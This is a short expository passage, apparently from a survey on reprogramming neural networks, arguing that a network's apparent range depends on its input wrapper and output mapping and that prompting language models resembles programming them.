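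Getting a network to do an easy task with a simple wrapper doesn't show that the network is general. In experiments by Rothermel and colleagues, a frozen random transformer reached at least 98% accuracy on MNIST without having learned anything before the digit task. A more informative measure is how much better the trained network does than a random one with the same wrapper and an equally careful search.

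A low score doesn't prove that a network has a narrow range either. The search may have failed, or, as Ye and colleagues showed in 2026, the output mapping may be too restricted to use what the network provides. Any claim about a network's range therefore has to specify the wrapper. The same ImageNet classifier can go from looking almost useless at classifying flowers to looking very capable when a fitted label table replaces an arbitrary one.

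Language models are the clearest example of how little a training task can reveal about what a model can do. They are trained largely on the seemingly narrow task of predicting the next token, but Qiu and colleagues note that suitable prompts can get them to perform tasks absent from their training text. A user can write such a prompt in ordinary words, without gradients or labelled examples, which is much closer to programming than searching for a frame of coloured noise.
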